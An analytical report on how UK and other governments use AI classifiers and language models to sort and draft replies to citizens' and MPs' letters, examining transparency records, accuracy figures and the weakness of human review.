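# Accountability when AI sorts and drafts government replies to citizens and legislators

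## How governments handle letters, and what accountability requires of a reply

Citizens write to governments to ask questions, object to policies and get mistakes corrected. Many also write to their elected representatives, who take the matter up with ministers. Large departments employ staff to sort this mail and make sure replies go out on time. The sorting, known as triage, means arranging the mail by topic, urgency or recipient and deciding what needs a reply. Since the late 2010s some departments have tried software for triage, and more recently language models, AI systems that produce text, to write first drafts of replies. An AI-drafted reply is one whose first draft a language model wrote, no matter who edits or signs it.

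Using AI to sort letters or draft replies can mean that nobody with the power to act on a letter reads it, and can make it unclear who is accountable for the result. The most important error is the wrong dismissal, in which a department closes a message that needed attention, moves it down the queue or answers it without addressing its point. Departments made this error long before they had AI. The United Kingdom is a good example because its government publishes its rules for handling letters and a public inquiry has questioned former ministers about their mail.

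### The path of a letter

Suppose a woman believes the Department for Work and Pensions was wrong to stop her benefit. She writes to her MP, who forwards her letter to the minister. Under the Cabinet Office's *Guide to Handling Correspondence* (2021), which sets rules for all UK government departments, a letter from an MP or a peer is ministerial correspondence, and a minister should normally sign the reply. If she had written to the department herself, her letter would have been "treat official" mail, which civil servants answer. The Cabinet Office first published the Guide in 2010 and last updated it in September 2024.

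The department's correspondence unit opens the letter, reads enough to identify its subject and logs it. The department then has at most 20 working days to reply, counted from the next day. Logging is tedious. Staff at the Department for Transport told a digital team that copying names and addresses from scanned mail into a database took time and easily introduced errors, according to PublicTechnology's *Department for Transport develops AI tool for handling correspondence*.

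The unit then allocates the letter. If it mostly concerns another department's business, the unit must ask that department within one working day to take it, and stays responsible until that department accepts. Otherwise, the unit has to find the right team in its own department, which can be hard because people change jobs and some letters raise odd subjects or need an answer from several teams. Somebody also has to decide whether to reply. The Cabinet Office lets departments leave a letter unanswered if it is, for example, offensive, illegible, vexatious or "for information only", provided that ministers approve (for MPs' letters) or the head of the unit does (for the public's). "For information only" is a wide category that could easily include a letter from a citizen who reports a fault without asking a question.

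AI is first used at triage, when a department decides which team should answer. In 2018 the Department for Transport, which received 70,000 items a year, trained a neural network on 5,000 parliamentary questions to pick the right team for each one. It picked correctly 90% of the time. Zach Arundel, a civil servant on the project, told PublicTechnology's readers that this was good for a proof of concept but probably not good enough for a product.

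The letter now reaches an official in a policy team, who reads it and writes the reply. Most officials work from standard lines, which are pre-approved sentences stating the department's position, and for a mass campaign they may send everyone the same text. Standard lines on how the benefit works will not settle the woman's case, so someone has to look up her file. Drafting is the other stage where AI is used. A language model writes the first draft, and the official edits it instead of writing the reply.

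Colleagues then clear the draft. In May 2024, the Department for Transport lengthened its own deadline from 10 to 15 days to allow for more clearance, according to a note in the Cabinet Office's *Data on responses to correspondence from MPs and Peers in 2024* (2025). The cleared draft goes to the minister's private office, the civil servants who manage the minister's papers and diary.

How ministers' offices handle letters is unusually well documented because of the inquiry into Horizon, the Post Office computer system whose false shortfalls led to the wrongful prosecution of people who ran local post offices. *First Witness Statement of Rt. Hon Sir Ed Davey* (Davey, 2024) covers his time as postal affairs minister from 2010 to 2012, when his nightly box of papers generally held 20 to 25 draft replies, sometimes without the letters they answered. He signed each reply without spending much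 time on it unless officials had flagged the case or something struck him as he read. Jo Swinson, who later held the same brief, told the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2024) that yellow folders held replies on familiar issues, which she signed on the basis of pre-agreed wording, while orange folders held bespoke replies, usually clipped to the original letter so that she could scan it and make changes. Kelly Tolhurst, another former minister, told the inquiry that her private secretaries dealt with some letters on her behalf and referred others to officials for advice.

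One letter shows how this arrangement could fail. On 20 May 2010 Alan Bates, writing for a group of sub-postmasters, asked Davey for a meeting to present their case against Horizon. Officials drafted a refusal on the ground that the system was an operational matter for the Post Office. Davey signed it. He supposes he did so quickly, and thinks it unlikely that he ever saw Bates's letter. The reply went out about a week and a half after the letter, well within today's limit. Bates wrote again in July, plainly angry. This time officials showed the letter to the minister, who agreed to meet him. Davey doubts that an earlier meeting would have changed events, since he expects the Post Office would have given him the same false assurances. He may be right, but the dismissal was still wrong, and it had passed every approval the process required.

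In AI policy, a minister who signs such drafts is a "human in the loop", meaning a person who must review or approve a system's output before it takes effect. This check was already weak when people did all the work.

Finally, the department should file the letter and the reply. Vince Cable, Business Secretary from 2010 to 2015, told the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry that as his department moved from paper to email, "complete records were not kept". When Davey asked for the minutes of his meeting with Bates, the successor department did not hold them or could not find them.

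Without AI, a clerk reads each letter to decide where to send it, and an official reads it to write the reply. Those who clear the reply, and the minister who signs it, may see only the draft. The drafting official may well be the only person in the department who has read the whole letter closely, and if AI drafts the reply, the official can skip that reading.

### Four functions of correspondence

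The most obvious purpose of a reply is to answer the person who wrote. The Cabinet Office defines a substantive reply as one that deals with "all or most of the points or questions raised".

She also wants her benefit back, so her letter is a way to get a mistake in her case corrected. Jacob Rees-Mogg, the minister who introduced the Guide, wrote in its foreword that letters to ministers had been essential in getting an eight-year-old constituent the medicine he needed. A courteous explanation of the benefit rules would answer the woman's letter without correcting the mistake.

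If the department has stopped other people's benefits for the same reason, her letter is a warning of a fault in the policy or in the system that applies it. One letter rarely proves such a fault, so somebody has to notice that several letters are similar. In the Horizon affair, many MPs sent ministers detailed letters about constituents who ran post offices, as the BBC's *Why weren't concerns over the plight of sub-postmasters listened to?* pointed out. Software could make such a pattern easier to see by grouping similar letters, or hide it by matching each letter to the nearest standard line.

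Because an MP forwarded the letter, it is also a form of scrutiny, with a legislator asking the executive to account for what it has done. This function depends most directly on the reply being true. An MP who receives a wrong account may drop the case or repeat the error in Parliament.

### What accountability requires

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article on European government, Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor, such as a minister or an agency, and a forum, such as a parliament, a court or a journalist. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. This definition has become a standard reference, though people often use the word more loosely to mean openness or good conduct.

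Bovens did not count publishing information as accountability, because no particular forum has to examine it. He did not count consulting people beforehand either, because an account comes after the fact. He required that consequences be possible, though they need not occur. They range from fines to bad publicity and calls for a minister's resignation. He also excluded propaganda and "the provision of information or instructions to the general public" from account-giving.

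That exclusion matters for standard lines. If the reply to the woman describes the benefit and praises the government's record on it, the department has informed her without explaining its conduct towards her. She can write back and object, but she has little power to impose consequences. Her MP has more, including questions and debates in the House of Commons, which is a good reason to send the letter through the MP. As for who must explain, *Devolution Guidance Note 2*, the UK guidance on letters about devolved matters, places responsibility for proper handling "ultimately with individual Ministers". Ministers remain responsible when a junior official or a language model drafts the reply.

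Some replies only give information, such as the pension age or the closing date of a consultation. Others announce or defend a decision, such as a refusal to restore a benefit. The two are easy to confuse. Davey's first letter to Bates turned down a meeting, but it explained the refusal by describing ministers' relationship to the Post Office, which reads like information. A mistake in a decision can deprive the reader of a benefit, not just mislead her as a mistake in information would. Her legal remedies may also depend on whether the letter contains a decision.

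Someone who is unhappy with a decision, or with how an office has behaved, can do more than write another letter. A complaint asks a public body to look into how it treated a person. The body's final response should explain what it investigated, how it reached its view and where the person can go next, according to the Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman's *Writing and communicating your final response*. A request for internal review asks the same body to reconsider its decision, usually through an official who did not make it. In a merits review, a tribunal or official can replace the decision with a better one. An ombudsman is an independent official who investigates complaints about public bodies and usually recommends remedies but cannot order them. Bovens still counted ombudsmen as forums, because a parliament can put pressure on a minister who ignores them.

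An ordinary letter does not start any of these by itself. On its *Government Correspondence Hub*, a guidance page for the public, the UK government separates correspondence from complaints and requests for information. Triage therefore includes recognising complaints that look like ordinary letters. If a sorter misses one, the writer may not get a formal investigation.

### How many letters, and what the government measures

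The Cabinet Office's *Data on responses to correspondence from MPs and Peers in 2025* (2026) records a total of 181,927 items for the year. Its releases for 2022, 2023 and 2024 give the totals for those years.

| Year | Items from MPs and peers | Answered within 20 working days | Items for the immigration bodies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 286,660 | 53% | 127,567 |
| 2023 | 206,515 | 79% | 85,866 |
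| 2024 | 139,090 | 79% | 55,945 |
| 2025 | 181,927 | 71% | 62,642 |

The 31% rise in 2025 looks large mainly because 2024 was low. Parliament dissolved for an election that May, and new MPs took months to set up their offices. The immigration bodies received about a third of the mail in 2025 and answered 89% of it on time, while the rest of government answered just under 62% on time. The Department for Work and Pensions, where the woman's letter would go, answered 36% on time.

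These releases measure performance only by timeliness. Departments cannot meet the target by sending a holding reply, which apologises for a delay, because it does not count as clearing a case. But the figures do not distinguish replies that dealt with the question from those that missed it, or show how many people had to write again.

The published figures also leave out letters that citizens send to departments directly. In *Members: Correspondence*, a written answer to Parliament, Oppong-Asare (2025) confirmed that the Cabinet Office publishes response times only for parliamentarians. The figures therefore probably omit most of the mail that a department might hand to AI. The Department for Transport's 70,000 items a year in 2018 included emails from the public, while MPs and peers sent it 6,625 items in 2025. The comparison is rough because the years differ.

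### Replies before AI

Robin Watts, who now works for the consultancy Public Digital, drafted about 100 ministerial replies in four years as a civil servant. *The correspondence system is adrift from its purpose* (Watts, July 2026) describes a system that takes in widely varying personal circumstances and sends back a generic statement of existing policy. In a longer account, *Why the UK Government correspondence system fails citizens* (Public Digital, 2026), he wrote that each policy team keeps a script of bullet points it has authorised for public use, and drafters pick the most relevant. The scripts explain and champion what the government is already doing, but they express no doubts and don't state trade-offs frankly. Junior officials find them safe, because a sentence from outside the script might be wrong, or might end up in the press or in court. In time, he wrote, these officials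 stop trying to answer the question and stop asking their managers why they can't. In his experience many replies, if not most, fell well short of the official standard, and some correspondents wrote back repeatedly, with growing anger, to point out that nobody had answered them.

This is one man's recollection, and his firm advises public bodies on reform. He gives no count of bad replies, and nobody could check one against the Cabinet Office's data. Still, his scripts sound much like the pre-agreed wording in Swinson's yellow folders, and his account fits Davey's memory of signing drafts at night. The practice he describes is a fairer baseline for judging an AI-drafted reply than the careful personal letter the Guide describes.

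Watts sees a role for AI in drafting, and he expects the number of letters to rise as AI makes them easier to write. He worries that AI amplifies the way an organisation already works. While he was in government, he often saw intranet notices celebrating faster replies, new case software and experiments with AI drafting, but never one about answering questions more fully. An MP showed the same priority in April 2026 by asking the Cabinet Office how it would speed up its replies. Thomas-Symonds (2026), in *Cabinet Office: Correspondence*, answered that the department regularly reviews its processes, "including the use of new digital tools".

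## What official records show about tools that sort incoming letters

Much of what the public can learn about these tools comes from transparency records, which UK government bodies publish under a common standard to describe their algorithmic tools. Central government departments have had to publish them since February 2024. The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) requires a record for any tool that deals directly with the public or has "a significant influence on a decision-making process with public effect". Triage can count as influence, so a tool that sorts citizens' letters should normally have a record.

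British departments write these records about their own tools, and no regulator checks them. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026) compares the British register with China's, where companies must file details with a regulator before launching a service. British departments face no penalty if a record is missing or out of date. A "senior responsible owner" in each department answers for the record's accuracy, and the department decides which changes to a tool require an update. The register held about eighty records by 2025. The team that runs it still planned to assess whether the records achieve their purpose, according to the Government Digital Service's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025).

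Some uses of AI leave no record because the policy exempts ad hoc use of language models, such as a civil servant having Microsoft Copilot summarise a meeting. It is less clear whether the exemption covers an official who pastes a citizen's letter into the same assistant, because the policy also treats the processing of complaints as something that affects the public. Departments can leave out details that they could refuse to release under freedom of information law. The ICO, the UK's information regulator, has already considered one dispute about information that the Department for Work and Pensions held back for later publication.

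Official records are good evidence that a tool exists and of roughly how it works, because a department has little reason to invent either. A poor accuracy figure is also believable, because it makes the department look bad. An assurance that staff check everything is weaker evidence, because a department would want readers to believe it and no independent observer has watched the staff work.

### The Foreign Office's email triage

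Since March 2024, software has processed every email to the main correspondence address of the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office (FCDO) before staff deal with it. The address serves the public and parliamentarians, and receives an average of 30,540 emails a month. The department published its record, FCDO's *Correspondence Triage*, in December 2025.

Suppose a man emails to ask what the department is doing for his brother, who is in jail abroad. His email first goes through the ordinary spam filter. A group of small models then extracts details, including his name and address, the minister he is writing to, any cities or countries he mentions and the language he writes in. Another group, which runs on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and a smaller version of it, sorts the email by content. The main classifier labels it to be forwarded to another department, answered with a particular standard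 response or turned into a case. Other models assign a theme, a sub-theme and up to three key terms, and classify his request or his mood. If the email becomes a case, a software robot enters the details in eCase, the department's case management system. The tool can suggest a standard response to a petition or other repeated enquiry, but staff prepare, approve and send every reply.

Another model, "No Response Required", returns true or false for each email, with its reasoning and a citation. True means the email doesn't warrant a reply because it contains offensive language or lacks a policy question. These grounds resemble the Cabinet Office's exemptions for offensive letters and letters "for information only", and carry the same danger. If the man describes his brother's arrest at length but never quite asks a question, the model could return true. The department runs this model early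 in the chain so that offensive emails don't slow the system down or use up AI credits.

The main classifier chooses the right category for about 60% of emails, up from about 34% for the model it replaced. The FCDO reports much better results for some narrower tasks, including 90% accuracy for "No Response Required" in user acceptance testing, a trial that staff carry out before a release. It doesn't say how many emails the trial used, or how many of the errors were emails that needed a response but were marked as not needing one.

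An older email classifier gives another reason for caution about the 90%. Elsewhere in the record, the department puts that classifier's accuracy at 73%. If this is the model that it later "found" to be about 34% accurate, the model did far worse on later checks than on its original test. The department doesn't explain the gap. The test material is a likely cause, since the developers had trained the classifier on 454 emails or parts of emails, shortened to the portion that showed the category. Real emails may not state their point until late, or may make more than one. The figure for "No Response Required" could fall in the same way on ordinary mail.

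The FCDO's main safeguard is human review. It says that "all emails are reviewed once they have been triaged", that the team member who handles an email can overwrite any label, and that a project team monitors performance. If staff review the labels carefully, a classifier that is right 60% of the time does little harm, because they correct the other 40%.

Reviewers seem more likely to look quickly at most emails than to read them in full. An average of 30,540 emails a month is about 1,450 per working day. Spending a minute on each would take 24 hours of staff time a day, which three or four people could manage, but five minutes on each would take about 120 hours. The FCDO doesn't publish the size of the team or say whether reviewers read the whole email or only its summary and labels. It claims that the tool saves several hours of work a day for multiple team members. Some of that saving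 must come from data entry, which the robot now does, but a review as thorough as the old manual sorting would reduce the saving.

Under "Appeals and review" the department wrote "N/A" and explained that triage does not affect anyone's right to challenge the response they get. That explanation covers only people who get a response. If the software marks an email as needing none, and a busy reviewer agrees, the writer has no response to challenge and may never learn that anyone made a decision. Another safeguard in the record is that people will check all information "before submitting a response to a member of the public", but this does not apply when the department sends no response.

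The department lists wrong names or email addresses in the case file as its key risk. It also mentions that the robot might stop working. It does not list wrongly dismissing an email as a risk, though it built a model to pick out emails that can go unanswered.

The last risk in the record is that Microsoft, which supplies the platform, can block an email that its content filter classes as offensive or too sensitive. The language model then returns nothing useful, and the FCDO classifies the email as offensive, after which a member of staff can review it. If the man whose brother is in prison describes torture in detail, the filter may treat his email much as it would treat abuse. The reviewer would then see it labelled "offensive", which is also one of the two grounds for sending no reply. Anyone who opened the email would see the mistake at once, but a reviewer clearing a long list of abusive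 emails might not open it. The department gives no figures for how often the filter blocks an email, or how many of the blocked emails were from people in distress.

Such a case might be hard to investigate later because the tool deletes its data after 60 days. The department often also logs letters from the public and parliamentarians in eCase, but an email that never became a case might leave little record of why it didn't.

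### Letters to the Department for Work and Pensions

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) receives about 25,000 documents a day that are not on one of its own forms, such as letters from people whose benefits were wrongly stopped. It calls this post "whitemail". DWP's *Whitemail Insights and Vulnerability Scanner*, a record from November 2025, describes two tools that process whitemail. The department developed them with the consultancy Accenture.

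Staff scan the letter. Software then converts it to text, including any handwriting, and removes personal data. The Vulnerability Scanner checks the text for signs of eight kinds of vulnerability, such as financial hardship, domestic abuse or a risk of suicide. If it finds one, the letter's reference number goes on a daily list. An analytics team assesses the list and passes cases to the staff who handle the benefit or to teams that support vulnerable people. If the scanner finds none, the second tool gives the letter one of nine labels, such as "change of address", and staff use the label to send the letter to the right benefit team.

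Both tools use a version of BART, a model that Facebook's researchers released in 2019. This version can do "zero-shot" classification, which means it sorts letters into categories without having learned from examples of those categories. It was trained on pairs of sentences to estimate whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. To classify a letter, the software treats the letter as the first sentence and a statement such as "this letter is about financial hardship" as the second. For each theme, it calculates how likely it is that the letter implies the statement, and applies the label if the result passes a threshold.

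This method suits a department that has few labelled letters or doesn't want to show real ones to developers. But the result depends on how the developers word each statement and where they set the threshold, both of which DWP adjusted during testing. A letter that says "I can't afford to eat" is much easier to sort than one from a man who writes that he has found a new home for his dog and won't need his payments after Friday, because the man never mentions the danger.

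The redaction may make this worse. DWP says it removes "protected characteristics" before the analysis. In British equality law these include disability, which can cover long-term mental illness, but mental health is one of the themes the scanner is supposed to find. DWP doesn't explain how the software removes details of disability without also removing the mentions of mental health it needs.

For development, DWP used at least 15 synthetic documents per theme, some publicly available examples and two redacted real letters. It reports that the model performed "without failure" on its test data. This is weak evidence for a tool that processes 25,000 documents a day. A model that misses 18% of letters on a theme would still get all 15 right about one time in twenty, even if those 15 were a random sample of real letters. Synthetic letters may also be easier to classify than letters from people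 in crisis, because somebody who writes a test letter about suicide knows what the scanner is looking for.

After launch, staff reviewed the scanner's outputs every day and adjusted the thresholds. These reviews are better evidence than the synthetic test, and DWP reports that precision, the share of flagged letters that deserved a flag, improved. It published no figures for precision or for recall, the share of vulnerable writers whom the scanner finds. DWP also doesn't say whether staff read a sample of the letters that the scanner did not flag, which they would have to do to measure recall.

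DWP nevertheless concluded that "no key risk was identified at any stage" of development or live use. The claim had some basis, since the tools went through several internal reviews, a data protection assessment and an external assessment. But the reviews that DWP describes concerned performance and security, compliance with standards and the protection of personal information. The scanner could miss a letter from a suicidal person and label it "change of bank", which is surely a risk even if DWP has good reason to think it rare.

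DWP says the scanner is an extra service: existing casework continues, staff still assess each document, and the tools are not used to decide who gets a benefit. This is its answer to the common objection that moving some letters to the front of the queue pushes the others back. If that is right, someone whose letter the scanner misses is no worse off than before.

I find this convincing only if DWP has spare staff. When the same people handle urgent and ordinary letters, time spent on one kind delays the other. The department doesn't say whether it hired anyone to handle the flagged cases, and its late replies to MPs and peers suggest it has little slack. It also lists less time spent on manual sorting as a benefit, so the tools must have taken over some work that people used to do. Even so, finding a suicidal claimant a week earlier could easily be worth a short delay for thousands of people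 who are reporting a new address. But the woman with the stopped benefit may be one of those who wait, and if her letter mentions that she has moved, it could also go to the wrong people.

### Messages in the Universal Credit journal

Claimants of Universal Credit, the main British benefit for working-age people on low incomes, write to their case managers in a "journal" in their online account. In January 2025, the permanent secretary of the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) told MPs that the department would use technology to identify people at serious risk of harm, according to PublicTechnology's *DWP deploys algorithm for UC journals to detect risk of harm* (2025). The record for the resulting tool, DWP's *Urgent Journal Messages*, appeared in October 2025. The tool checks about 2 million messages a month.

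The software is much simpler than a language model. It searches each message for particular words and phrases, each with its own weight, and uses logistic regression to combine the weights into a probability that the message is urgent. If the probability passes a threshold, the message shows up in red on the case manager's screen. Specialist staff used to add these flags by hand, which took more than 24 hours.

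DWP reports that the tool had a precision of 15.3% and a recall of 79.7% in 2024. For every 1,000 urgent messages, it flags about 800 and misses about 200. It also flags about 4,400 messages that aren't urgent. The department says low precision is to be expected when the tool is looking for something rare. That's fair, and a false alarm takes up little of a case manager's time. But low precision could become a problem if case managers, who see six or seven red messages for each real emergency, start to take the colour less seriously.

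The true recall may be lower than 79.7%. The developers trained the model on messages flagged by specialist staff, who had only flagged those with certain key words. DWP acknowledges that urgent messages without those words may be labelled non-urgent in the data. If the 2024 figures rest on similar labels, they measure how well the model finds the emergencies that the old process found, and don't count those that both missed. DWP also acknowledges that unusual spelling is a weakness.

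As a safeguard, case managers answer every message in the normal way, whether or not it is flagged, and can add or remove flags themselves. An unflagged message from someone in danger still reaches a case manager, but perhaps too late, so the likely harm is delay.

DWP published this record four weeks before the one for the whitemail scanner. Both tools look for people at risk and can miss them. For the journal tool, the department gave a miss rate and explained where it might be too optimistic. For the scanner, it gave no miss rate and reported no key risk. This difference probably has more to do with who filled in the form and what they had measured than with how safe the tools are, as nothing in the two records suggests that the scanner is safer.

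### Questions from members of Parliament

MPs also send ministers written parliamentary questions, which ministers must answer in public. Departments answered 80,810 of them in 2025 at an average cost of £219, according to the Procedure Committee (2026), the MPs who oversee the rules of the House of Commons. Before a question reaches a department, clerks in the Commons Table Office check it against those rules. One rule bars a question that a minister has already answered, unless circumstances have changed.

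In May 2026 the Commons gave the clerks an AI tool that finds such duplicates, according to an official answer reprinted in Parallel Parliament's *Written Questions* (2026). The tool lists earlier questions that are at least 80% similar to the new one, and a clerk decides whether the rule applies. In August Kevin Hollinrake, a Conservative MP, asked what assessment the House had made of the tool's accuracy. The reply, in UK Parliament's *Written Questions* (2026), gave no accuracy figure but said that the Table Office found the tool helpful and would happily demonstrate it to any member.

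The clerks had described the tool's early use to the Procedure Committee in June (*Oral evidence*, 2026). Farrah Bhatti, who runs the Table Office, said that on one day an MP had submitted 16 questions, seven of which repeated the MP's own questions from recent weeks or months. Catching such repeats is the tool's best use. Clerks had struggled to do it by memory and keyword search, and by June 500 or 600 questions a day had become normal. The House does not seem to be using AI to turn more questions away. Clerks used to query about 25% of questions with the MP who had asked them, and by June the share was 6%.

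The harder cases are questions that MPs repeat because the first answer was inadequate. The Procedure Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) records one that Sir Christopher Chope, a Conservative MP, raised in July with Seema Malhotra, a Foreign Office minister. A colleague had asked whether the department had paid a particular lobbying firm since July 2024. The published answer referred him to government websites that list contracts and large payments. Chope had searched them and given up. He suggested that departments get more questions because they don't answer the first one, and Malhotra replied that the MP could ask another question.

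If he does, and uses much the same words, the software will find a match. The clerk then has to decide whether the minister has already answered, but Bhatti told the committee that her office has no authority over the quality of answers. Her staff can help the MP write a more pointed follow-up, but this safeguard relies on the MP to persist. Self (2026) reported in *Government backs overhaul of written parliamentary questions* that the government has backed a limit on questions submitted during recesses, so MPs may soon have less room to follow up then.

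Foreign Office staff make a similar check on questions that pass the Table Office. They group questions that one answer might cover and look for any that the department has answered before. For those, they may draft an "I refer" answer, which directs the MP to the earlier reply. Malhotra said that the number of "I refer" answers had risen by about 39%. She also said that she reads every such question and the earlier answer to check that the answer is still up to date. Policy officials, drafters and political advisers handle the questions before she does, so more people see an MP's question than see a letter from the public.

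The department hopes to use AI to help with the grouping once it gets a new case management system, probably in early 2027. Malhotra said a human would still be involved at every stage where the department makes a decision. Aidan Liddle, head of the department's parliamentary office, sat beside her. The holder of his post is also the senior responsible owner of the email triage tool, so for this tool at least, Parliament knows which official to question.

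The Procedure Committee welcomed the use of AI to process questions faster, both in the Commons and in government. It added that MPs and ministers must keep full responsibility for the content when AI helps them draft a question or an answer.

### Canada's register

In November 2025, Canada published a register of AI systems in its federal government. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) studied all 409 entries, which came from 42 of more than 200 organisations. Departments used 86% of the systems internally, mostly to save time.

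Several entries describe triage. One system, at the department that runs employment insurance, identifies cases in which a recalculation "will not result in any change". It resembles the Foreign Office's "No Response Required", since both pick out work that staff can apparently skip. If the model wrongly put someone's case in this group, that person would be in much the same position as a citizen whose email went unanswered.

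The Canadian entries contain less information about such errors than the British records do. Das and colleagues list fields for a system's purpose, users, data, developer and results, but none for human review or appeals. They found that entries rarely explain how staff learn to interpret a system's output or recognise its failures, and that many don't mention uncertainty. Their study covers what departments wrote, not how the systems perform, so it can't show that the Canadian tools are worse. The British form seems useful by comparison, because the FCDO had to fill in a field on appeals, and the public can see that it wrote "N/A" and ask why.

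Both countries' approaches lack legal force, which is not unusual. *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (2026) cites a 2024 comparison of five jurisdictions by Leslie and Selman, which found that no country had set comprehensive, court-enforceable disclosure standards for public-sector AI.

### Who reads the message

The British tools change who sees a message first more than they change who is supposed to read it. The table below is based on the institutions' own accounts. Its fourth column lists the people each institution expects to read the whole message, though they may not do so in practice.

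| Message | When | Who or what sees it first | Who should read it in full | Who may never see it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email to the Foreign Office | Before | Correspondence staff | The official who drafts a reply | Policy officials, if correspondence staff decide it needs no reply |
| | After | Classifiers and a content filter | The official who drafts a reply; correspondence staff review the triage, perhaps without a full reading | Policy officials, if the software marks it as needing no reply and the reviewer agrees |
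| Letter to DWP | Before | Staff who sort the post | Staff who handle the claim | Specialist support teams, unless a colleague refers it |
| | After | Redaction software and the Vulnerability Scanner | Staff who handle the claim | The analytics team and specialist support teams, if the scanner misses it and no colleague refers it |
| Universal Credit journal message | Before | Specialist staff if it contains certain key words, otherwise the case manager | The case manager | Specialist staff, if it lacks the key words |
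| | After | The urgency model | The case manager, later if the model misses it | Specialist staff, who no longer flag messages by hand |
| MP's written question | Before | A Table Office clerk | The clerk, then officials and the minister | Officials and the minister, if the clerk spots a duplicate and the MP withdraws it |
| | After | A clerk, with a list of similar questions from the duplicate detector | The clerk, then officials and the minister | Officials and the minister, if the MP withdraws it as a duplicate, which the software now makes easier to spot |

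## What records and trials show about tools that draft replies

There is less public evidence about AI-drafted replies than about triage. A British department has described its drafting tool in detail, but did so before staff had tested it. A New Zealand ministry tested AI drafts and published the scores, but only seven people took part.

### The Department for Education's drafting tool

Suppose a father emails the UK Department for Education because his daughter didn't get a place at her brother's school. He missed the appeal deadline because he was in hospital, and he asks what he can do now. *DfE: Correspondence Drafter*, the department's transparency record from December 2025, explains how a new tool would help staff answer him.

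A member of the correspondence team pastes the body of his email into a text box and presses a button. The tool then uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which software fetches passages from a chosen set of documents and a language model writes from them. Here the documents are briefing packs containing the department's standard lines on subjects such as school admissions.

The software has already converted the packs into vectors, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. Texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, so the software can find a passage about late appeals even if the father never uses those words. It converts his email into a vector too, finds the closest passages and gives them to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which writes a reply email. The official reads the draft and can edit it, rewrite it or have the tool change its tone. They then copy the text into a new email,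 check it again, add the father's address and send it.

Staff used to search the packs themselves and paste in the relevant lines. The tool speeds this up but keeps the main weakness, that a standard line may not fit the situation of the person who wrote. To stop GPT-4o from inventing facts, the developers restricted it to the packs. If an email concerns a topic outside them, the tool should return an apology saying that the information is not available. The restriction helps less when the packs cover the topic but not the person's problem. The admissions pack probably explains how to appeal, so the tool could wrongly dismiss the person with a clear and accurate account of the ordinary process that never mentions the missed deadline.

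The packs can also be out of date. One list of source documents includes a brief on period products from October 2022 and one on English from August 2023. A second list has briefs on apprenticeships and behaviour from 2025, but also one on free schools from June 2024, the month before Labour replaced the Conservatives in government. Free schools were a flagship Conservative policy, so a reply that relied on this brief could state the previous government's position. An old brief may still be correct, and the department may have used some of these only for testing. But the search selects documents by similarity of meaning and, as far as the record shows, doesn't take their age into account. Policy teams maintain the packs, and the department doesn't explain how the tool would stop using one they had replaced. This will matter more as the tool expands from four packs to about 400, each 20 to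 200 pages long.

About 1,000 queries a month need a response, and the department expects the finished tool to handle 800 of them. It estimates that the average drafting time will fall from about 30 minutes to one. That would save almost 390 hours a month, the work of two or three full-time officials. But at a normal reading speed, an official needs more than two minutes just to read a 300-word email and a 300-word reply, before checking the reply against a briefing pack. Either the real saving will be smaller or some officials will not read both texts properly.

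The department wants to spend the time it saves on complex and urgent work. If it does, the father could benefit, because his kind of case needs an official's attention. The department told the trade newspaper Schools Week that the tool would support some kinds of public correspondence from early 2026, but did not respond when asked whether it would lead to staff cuts (*DfE plans to use AI to help answer your emails*, 2026).

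The department had little evidence that the tool worked at the time of the record. The developers had compared drafts with expected answers but published no results, and user testing had not begun. The department nevertheless rated the risk that staff would rely too much on the tool as low, because a person checks the output. This reasoning is weak because people who are supposed to check a tool's output often don't check it enough, a tendency that psychologists call automation bias. The department cites no experiments on whether reviewers catch errors. The mitigations it lists are that the packs contain only public information and that staff can return to the manual process if they lose access to the tool. These protect confidentiality and keep work going during a breakdown, but they don't help an official notice that a fluent draft has missed the point.

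The department wrote under "Appeals and review" that the recipient can reply to ask further questions. This is better than the "N/A" in the Foreign Office's record, since the department at least assumed that the reader may be dissatisfied. But the father's second email would go back to the correspondence address, where an official could paste it into the same tool and get much the same passages. Schools Week could not establish whether the department would also use the tool for formal complaints. If it does, the response to a complaint about an AI-drafted reply could also be drafted by AI.

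Jen Persson, who directs the campaign group Defend Digital Me, told Schools Week that drafting tools rarely reduce the time and effort that letters take. She offered no figures, and the department has not yet published any from real use.

### Seven drafters in New Zealand

*Assessing the use of CoPilot to enhance Ministerial processes* (Templer and Jackson, 2026) reports the results of a study by New Zealand's Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment and researchers from Victoria University of Wellington. Officials at the ministry were already using Microsoft Copilot to draft ministers' letters, each in their own way, when the ministry decided to study the practice.

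The team tried three ways of instructing Copilot on 30 cases and chose the best. The chosen prompt specified who was writing and why, and the tone, structure, length and limits of the reply. Seven people then used this prompt in a workshop to answer letters at three levels of difficulty. Easy letters asked a routine question that the ministry had answered before, or needed only an acknowledgement. Moderate letters needed a tailored reply based on existing policy. Difficult letters needed new thinking or careful handling, such as complaints about the ministry's operations or letters on politically sensitive matters.

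Four of the drafters had supporting documents, such as earlier letters and policy papers, and three had none. Experts and managers marked each reply out of 30, with up to five points each for quality, relevance, accuracy, tone, policy alignment and completeness. The table gives every score and the mean for each group.

| Drafter | Supporting documents | Easy | Moderate | Difficult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
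| 1 | Yes | 30 | 28 | 24 |
| 2 | Yes | 27 | 22 | 19 |
| 3 | Yes | 26 | 29 | 30 |
| 4 | Yes | 30 | 29 | No score |
| **Mean** | **Yes** | **28.3** | **27.0** | **24.3** |
| 5 | No | 15 | 23 | 20 |
| 6 | No | 22 | 26 | 26 |
| 7 | No | 17 | 24 | 24 |
| **Mean** | **No** | **18.0** | **24.3** | **23.3** |

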